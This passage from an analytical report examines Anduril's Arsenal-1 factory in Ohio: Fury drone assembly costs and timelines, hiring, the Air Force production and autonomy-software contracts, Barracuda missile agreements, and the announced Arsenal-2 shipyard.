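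### Does a hand-built line fit the hyperscale argument?

Anduril has set up production quickly so far because it had little equipment to order, install and debug, and because it could train people in California while builders were still working on the Ohio factory.

The labour cost also looks tolerable for an aircraft as expensive as Fury. If all 30 members of the launch team had worked only on the first jet for the eighteen weeks from late March to late July, their pay would have come to about $1.4 million at the average salary Anduril promised Ohio for 2035. Inside Unmanned Systems puts the projected price of such aircraft at $25 million to $30 million, so the assembly team's wages would be about 5 percent of the price, even for the first jet. This estimate leaves out benefits, managers and the labour in purchased parts, though robots on the assembly line wouldn't make those parts any less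 expensive.

By the same reasoning, handwork makes less sense for cheap missiles. A Barracuda-500 costs about a hundredth as much as a Fury, and Anduril wants to make far more of them. A few hundred hours of skilled handwork would barely affect the price of a jet but could add substantially to the cost of a $216,000 missile. The Fury line is therefore weak evidence that Anduril can make tens of thousands of any product without automation.

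A line without robots also grows mainly by adding people. To run three shifts, Anduril needs roughly three times as many technicians as for one, in a region where other manufacturers are hiring too, so its claim about ordinary workers matters more. The first cohort spent about six months in California, but that is a poor guide to how long training takes, because the Ohio building wasn't ready and they were helping to build prototypes. Later classes, who train in Ohio on a working line, will be a better test of the claim.

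The factory's flexibility is harder to judge. Malone talks about a "fungible space and fungible workforce", and the space does seem easy to rearrange. But when reporters visited, the building had only one line, and nobody had yet moved a crew from jets to missiles and back. Specialisation could make such moves harder, because a technician who knows one station on Fury understands less of the aircraft, or easier, because Anduril can teach that person a station on another product fairly quickly.

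Little remains of "software-defined" manufacturing, because the line has hardly any automated machines for software to run. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Anduril Takes Software-Defined Approach to Hyperscale Defense Manufacturing* reports that Anduril defined the term as a layer of software that "runs and oversees all manufacturing processes". The idea was to put the intelligence in software that a company can change, rather than in machines that each repeat one task.

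Cushman reported in *Anduril looks to commercial industry as it aims to scale* that Arsenal OS links the whole company. It can therefore still coordinate people, such as the buyers, planners and technicians who all need to know when an engineer changes a bracket. Many manufacturers use software for the same purpose, though, and Anduril's managers mostly credited the line's speed to simple design, movable equipment and manual work. So far, the Fury line supports the manifesto's argument about design better than its argument about software.

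### From first part to finished aircraft

Anduril announced on 23 March 2026 that production had started. Flynn told Cushman that the company first planned to open the site at the beginning of 2027, then moved the date to mid-2026. Brose had said the site could be producing weapons by July, and Anduril beat that date by more than three months. The governor's office had instead promised the first products in July, a target Anduril met with a few days to spare.

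The company showed the first finished aircraft on 27 July, 557 days after announcing the project. The work took about 90 working days from the official start on 23 March, less than the 110 that one shift should need. This is a good result for a first aircraft from a new plant. Anduril hasn't said whether the team worked extra shifts or had assembled some sections before 23 March.

At the ceremony, Anduril emphasized the project's pace, saying "557 days ago, Arsenal-1 didn't exist", according to Quwa's *Anduril Rolls First Ohio-Built FQ-44A Fury Off the Arsenal-1 Line* (2026). WYSU noted that the main hangar, where workers had built the jet, was still incomplete. This hangar appears to be Building 1.

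IMPO's *Anduril's First Fury Aircraft Rolls Off the Line at Ohio Facility* compared the 18 months with the three to five years that new aircraft factories routinely take "from announcement to first delivery". The comparison favors Anduril, because the company started with a building someone else was already putting up and had finished an aircraft but not necessarily delivered it.

Production starts when workers begin assembling parts. After a finished aircraft leaves the last station, the manufacturer must test it on the ground and in the air, and the Air Force must inspect and accept it before taking delivery. As of mid-November 2026, neither Anduril nor the Air Force seems to have announced the first flight or delivery of a Fury built in Ohio.

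Fury's public test record comes from aircraft that were not built in Ohio. The type first flew on 31 October 2025 at Victorville, California, five months before the Ohio line opened. On 15 July 2026, twelve days before the first Ohio-built aircraft was complete, a Fury released an air-to-air missile against a simulated target over the Mojave Desert. These flights are good evidence that the design works, but they can't show whether the new workforce builds it as well as the people in Costa Mesa did.

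### Spending and hiring

It is unclear how much Anduril has spent. Breaking Defense wrote in March 2026 that the company had "sunk about $1 billion into the facility". That figure is almost certainly the commitment for the whole project, which is how Flynn described it to Cushman on the same press visit. Anduril is unlikely to have spent its full commitment for the decade by then, when one building was unfinished and only the walls of another were up.

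The lease also complicates the count. CT Realty said in 2025 that it owned the 500-acre site and called the project a build-to-suit deal, in which a developer builds for a particular tenant. Aviation Week later described the land as Anduril's recently acquired property, so some of it may have changed hands. If CT Realty paid for Building 1's shell, that was the developer's investment, not Anduril's, and the public terms don't make clear whether Ohio will count any of it towards the $910.5 million.

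The headcount is easier to follow:

- Anduril hired more than 50 people for Arsenal-1 in 2025.
- It employed 133 at the end of July 2026, according to Axios' *Anduril takes its first Ohio victory lap* (2026), or about 140 by a spokesperson's estimate.
- It passed 300 on 19 October, when a new class of employees arrived, according to J News Network's *Anduril’s Arsenal-1 workforce in Pickaway County passes 300 employees* (2026).

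In March the company had forecast 250 employees by the end of the year, and it passed that target ten weeks early. But Anduril had earlier estimated 301 employees at Building 1 by the end of 2026, in its 2025 application to Pickaway County for tax incentives. The October figure is roughly back in line with that original plan.

Three hundred employees are about 7.5 percent of the 4,008 that Anduril promised for 2035. To reach that number, it must add about 400 a year. Between late July and mid-October it hired around 13 a week, or nearly 700 a year, so it has shown it can recruit fast enough. Sustaining that hiring for nine years will depend on whether Anduril has enough weapons for the new employees to build.

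## Orders and output: what the factory has to make after June 2026

When workers started the first Ohio-built Fury in March 2026, Anduril had no production order for it. The Air Force had been paying the company since 2024 to develop and test the aircraft, but was still deciding whose combat drone to buy. Anduril wouldn't tell Breaking Defense how many Furies the development contract covered.

### Building before the order

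The Air Force could have chosen General Atomics alone, which has delivered hundreds of Predator and Reaper drones over the past 30 years. Its YFQ-42A also carries missiles internally, which makes it harder to spot on radar. That choice would have left Anduril with trained workers and nothing for them to build, and the company might have tried to recover its costs by selling to foreign governments, as Inside Unmanned Systems pointed out. Two other combat drones, the Kratos Valkyrie and the Boeing MQ-28, found buyers abroad after missing out on Increment 1.

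Anduril's loss would probably have been modest, because it had bought movable carts rather than robots and could have used the floor for another product. It was mainly risking wages, rent and the cost of parts. In return, it could show the Air Force a working production line.

It is unclear how much the line helped Anduril win. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who runs the Air Force's fighter purchases, said the service chose companies that could meet its schedule, cost and performance requirements, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force picks Anduril, General Atomics to build first operational CCA drones*. An open factory is good evidence that a company can meet the schedule, but General Atomics also won, and said its own manufacturing was "already well underway".

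### The contracts of 17 June 2026

The Air Force awarded Anduril and General Atomics contracts for the last stage of development and for the first three lots, or batches, of aircraft. It had reopened the competition to Boeing, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, which lost in 2024, but chose none of them. Anduril and General Atomics are to deliver a combined total of at least 150 aircraft by the end of the decade.

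The Air Force has not disclosed each company's share, the size of each lot or the value of the contracts. Helfrich said the two companies would have "equal opportunity" to receive orders. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*, he said the numbers will depend partly on how well each company can deliver "capability at speed and scale". Anduril could therefore get more of the work if General Atomics falls behind, and its early start in Ohio would be an advantage.

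A General Atomics prototype crashed in April after its autopilot miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity, and the company stopped test flights for about six weeks. Helfrich said the crash didn't affect the award.

Under the June contract, Anduril will deliver an initial set of Furies, and the Air Force can buy more lots over several years, according to Manufacturing Business Technology's *Pentagon Awards Production Contracts for New Unmanned Aircraft*. The contract did not commit the Air Force to buying a known number. The Air Force planned to award the first lot once the government's 2027 budget became law. It is unclear whether the Air Force has since awarded that lot.

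The Air Force asked for $996.5 million to start buying Increment 1 aircraft, which gives a rough idea of the first lot's size. At $30 million each, that would pay for 33 jets, or 16 or 17 for each company if they split the work equally. The real price is classified, but Helfrich says it is lower, so the money could buy more aircraft. Any spending on spare parts and support equipment would reduce the number.

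### Whose software will fly the jets

The Air Force buys the Fury airframe and its mission autonomy software separately. It chose six companies that can compete for software work over six years, according to its *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. It then picked three of them, Anduril, Shield AI and RTX Collins Aerospace, for a paid contest in two six-month rounds.

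The first round should end in mid-December 2026, when the Air Force will keep one or two companies. It plans to name a primary provider for Increment 1 by summer 2027. If Shield AI wins, Furies built in Ohio will fly on Shield AI's software. If Anduril wins, its software could also fly the General Atomics jets.

To make this possible, the government owns the standard that connects the software to the aircraft. In February 2026 a Fury flew a mission on Shield AI's software, switched to Anduril's in mid-air, and repeated the mission, according to Defense One's *Anduril* (2026). This is good evidence that the two packages are interchangeable on simple missions, but combat will be much more demanding.

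The software contest should not directly change how many airframes Anduril builds. But a Fury has little military use without adequate software, so the Air Force might have reason to slow its orders if all the competitors are late. Anduril could also lose some income from each jet. Even the winner will receive the full licence fee only if its software meets users' needs. The Air Force can buy licences from any of the six companies, and plans a large fly-off after three years to decide whether to switch.

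### More capacity than the Air Force needs

Anduril says the line can make 50 Furies a year on one shift and 150 on three. In July, Malone put the maximum at 12 a month (Donaldson, 2026, *Anduril Industries shows off first Ohio-built autonomous drone*). These figures are consistent with the line's design. If one shift finishes a jet every five working days, it produces about 50 a year, and three shifts at the same pace produce 150. If each station took 30 hours, as Malone hopes, three shifts could produce about 200.

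The table compares this capacity with some possible levels of demand. The demand figures are illustrative because the Air Force hasn't said how it will divide the work.

| Case | Furies a year |
|---|---|
| Capacity on one shift | 50 |
| Capacity on three shifts | 150 |
| Anduril builds half of 150 jets over three and a half years | 21 |
| Anduril builds all 150 over three and a half years | 43 |
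| Anduril builds half of another 850 over ten years | 43 |
| Anduril builds all 850 over ten years | 85 |

Anduril could therefore build every aircraft in the first three lots with a single shift, even if General Atomics built none. The current programme doesn't require Anduril's capacity to make 150 a year, though it would matter in a war or if the Air Force ordered many jets at once.

The 850 in the table is the rest of the roughly 1,000 combat drones the Air Force eventually wants. Some of the 850 would be later Increment 1 aircraft, which the service will buy only from Anduril and General Atomics. Before the June awards, the Air Force was discussing whether to buy more than the 100 Increment 1 jets it had first planned and introduce Increment 2 more slowly, which would help the Ohio factory.

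Increment 2 is less certain work. More than 20 companies can compete for the next design phase, and the Air Force expects to keep about six for prototyping, according to Quwa. The Air Force is still working out the requirements, so the winning design may be very different from the Fury.

Exports could add to the factory's work. Anduril appears to have marketed Fury to Australia and Japan. In June 2025 it also agreed to develop European versions of Fury and Barracuda with the German arms company Rheinmetall, according to Cushman's *Anduril partners with Rheinmetall to bring capabilities to European market*. But Rheinmetall might build the European Fury under licence in Germany, in which case Anduril would earn money from the sales without making the aircraft in Ohio.

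### Why the large numbers must come from missiles

Even at full capacity, Fury would account for only 150 of the tens of thousands of systems a year that Anduril promised, or less than 1 percent if the total were 20,000. Fury could bring in up to about $630 million a year, from 21 jets at $30 million each, but missiles and small drones have to make up almost all of the volume.

Anduril doesn't plan to make all of its small weapons in Ohio. Cushman reported that it builds the Altius family, small drones that can circle an area before diving at a target, in Atlanta. Barracuda is the best candidate for large numbers at Arsenal-1 because it is the only one of the factory's first three products with published plans for thousands a year.

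### The Barracuda agreements

Anduril has signed two framework agreements for the Barracuda-500. The first, announced on 13 May 2026, covers a version that the Army would launch from a shipping container. The second, from 15 July, covers versions that the Air Force would release from fighters and bombers or drop on pallets from cargo planes.

Anduril said the Army agreement covered at least 3,000 missiles over three years, with deliveries starting in the first half of 2027 (ASDNews, 2026). The Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, was more cautious, saying the agreement set the terms for future production contracts, including fixed prices for missiles in 2027 to 2029. The department would first buy test missiles from Anduril and three competitors, and the military would assess how useful they were, so the 3,000 figure is closer to a plan than an order.

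The July agreement is larger but no more binding. It is part of the Family of Affordable Mass Missiles, an Air Force programme to buy cruise missiles for about $218,000 each. *US Air Force turns to cheaper cruise missiles* (Scanlon, 2026) reported that the Air Force intends to buy up to 8,000 a year. That figure covers both fighter-launched and pallet-launched missiles from all the competing companies, although Airforce Technology (2026) described it as 8,000 Barracuda-500s. CoAspire and Zone 5 Technologies signed agreements on the same day as Anduril.

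Anduril expects to deliver missiles from 2027 until at least 2033. Before the government has to buy any, three things must happen:

- the missile must pass its tests
- the Air Force must select it in a competition
- Congress must provide the money.

At the time of the agreement, Congress had authorised the programme for five years, and the department was asking for seven.

If contracts follow, they will protect Anduril, because the Department of War plans to promise a minimum quantity at a fixed price. It also plans to divide the purchases among all the companies that qualify, and those that deliver on time can get more. The department wants several production lines that could expand quickly in a war, so it is paying for more lines than it would need in peacetime. This suits Anduril as a newcomer. Its chief business officer, Matt Steckman, has been pressing the Pentagon to split more large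 orders among competitors, according to *Anduril says Wall Street is next* (Salley, 2026). But each split also leaves Anduril with fewer missiles to build in its own factory.

If the Air Force buys the full 8,000 a year and Anduril gets a third of them, Anduril would make about 3,700 Barracuda-500s a year for the US military, including 1,000 for the Army. That is seven times the full production rate of the JASSM-ER missile, and would be a major achievement for a new company. But it is still well short of 10,000, even assuming all the planned purchases go through.

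### What Ohio would build

Anduril already makes Barracudas in Southern California, where it spent more than $40 million on a dedicated plant that opened in 2026. It plans to move production to Ohio eventually. In 2025 an Anduril manager said its Costa Mesa plant could make at most 2,000 Barracuda-500s a year, and Ohio would supply the rest of a possible 5,000, according to Defense Daily's *Ahead Of Orders, Anduril Plans To Produce New Cruise Missile At Scale*. By May 2026 Anduril was saying its factories could support a rate in the "high single-digit thousands" by the end of the year.

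Ohio would make about 1,700 of the 3,700 missiles in the example above if California kept making 2,000 a year, and all 3,700 if Anduril moved all of the work to Ohio. Either way, the company would have capacity for at least twice as many missiles as the example requires.

The missile's design looks promising because Anduril says workers can assemble the surface-launched version in 30 hours with ten common hand tools. If that means 30 hours of labour, the wages at the average salary Anduril promised Ohio would be about $1,900, less than 1 percent of the missile's target price. Anduril could then afford to assemble even a cheap missile by hand, and wouldn't need robots to make thousands. The 30-hour figure is the company's own, though, and doesn't include the labour in purchased components.

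Parts are a more likely obstacle. Anduril says that 70 percent of the missile consists of commodity components and that several vendors offer competing designs for the remaining 30 percent. The surface-launched version also needs a solid rocket motor for launch. Anduril makes these motors at a plant in Mississippi, on which it has spent $75 million of its own money and $58 million from the government. Owning the plant removes one possible bottleneck, but Anduril still needs enough warheads.

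Missiles that are easy to build create few assembly jobs. At 30 hours per missile, and assuming each person works 1,800 hours a year, about 60 people could assemble 3,700 missiles a year, and about 330 could assemble 20,000. Fury takes much more labour. If the launch team of 30 spent all its time on the first jet, building 21 a year at that pace would take about 250 people, though fewer would be needed as they got faster.

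On these rough numbers, Anduril could meet likely US demand for both products with around 300 assembly workers, but it promised Ohio 4,008 jobs. Engineers, inspectors, warehouse staff and people making parts would fill some of the difference, but Anduril would probably also need several other successful products or far larger orders to reach that total. The military wants weapons that take little work to build, which partly conflicts with Ohio's interest in jobs.

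### The other product lines

In March 2026, Anduril said that Arsenal-1 would be making Barracuda, Roadrunner and a classified product by the end of the year. As of mid-November, the company does not seem to have announced that it had started making any of them in Ohio. Anduril mentioned continued hiring but no new production line in an October announcement reported by J News Network.

Anduril may have installed equipment or begun work without saying so, especially on the classified product. As a private company, it doesn't have to publish its production rate or order backlog. Steckman said in November that Anduril hoped to go public within two years, which would require it to disclose much more. For now, Fury is the only product Anduril has publicly shown coming out of Arsenal-1.

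A Barracuda line would be the most informative of the three because it would show whether Anduril can move a product between states without losing months of output, and whether workers trained to build a jet can switch to building a missile.

### The test record

Orders also depend on whether the weapons work. The Air Force reported on 28 July that its personnel had flown Fury on several sorties during an exercise at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. The unit wanted to learn how to operate the drones away from a normal test site, including from dispersed locations. By September, Fury had flown alongside F-35 fighters, according to *Anduril’s YFQ-44A Fury CCA Has Flown Alongside F-35s* (Newdick, 2026). This was an early step, and Anduril was still working towards a full demonstration of the two aircraft fighting as a team.

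The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that a mechanical problem had damaged the engine of an Anduril Fury in a ground test that summer, and that drone boats running Anduril's software had failed during a Navy exercise. Anduril replied that such problems are normal in weapons development and that these hadn't revealed fundamental flaws in its technology.

That is a reasonable defence of a prototype, and Fury did fly a few months after the engine problem, but it becomes less reassuring as production speeds up. If Anduril finds a design fault after building two jets, it can fix both cheaply, but if it has built 50, it has to ground them all or accept the fault. The Air Force's modest early orders give the company time to find such problems.

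### A second Arsenal

On 6 October 2026 Anduril and the White House announced Arsenal-2, a "software-defined" shipyard in Baltimore County, Maryland, according to *White House, Anduril announce plans for new ‘software-defined’ shipyard* (Harper, 2026). The yard will make parts for the Navy's Virginia-class attack submarines. Anduril plans to invest $3.7 billion, four times its commitment in Ohio, and expects to open the yard by the end of the decade, according to *Anduril, US Navy invest $6.6 billion to boost submarine parts production* (Gomes and Tiwary, 2026).

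Anduril is therefore extending the Arsenal name and its claims about software to a much larger project while Arsenal-1 has one publicly confirmed product and a small part of its planned floor space. Investors and officials evidently didn't wait for results from Ohio. But Anduril has taken less risk on demand this time, because the Navy awarded it a contract worth up to $2.9 billion, with payments tied to what it produces, years before the shipyard is due to open. In Ohio, the company got its production contract after it had started building.
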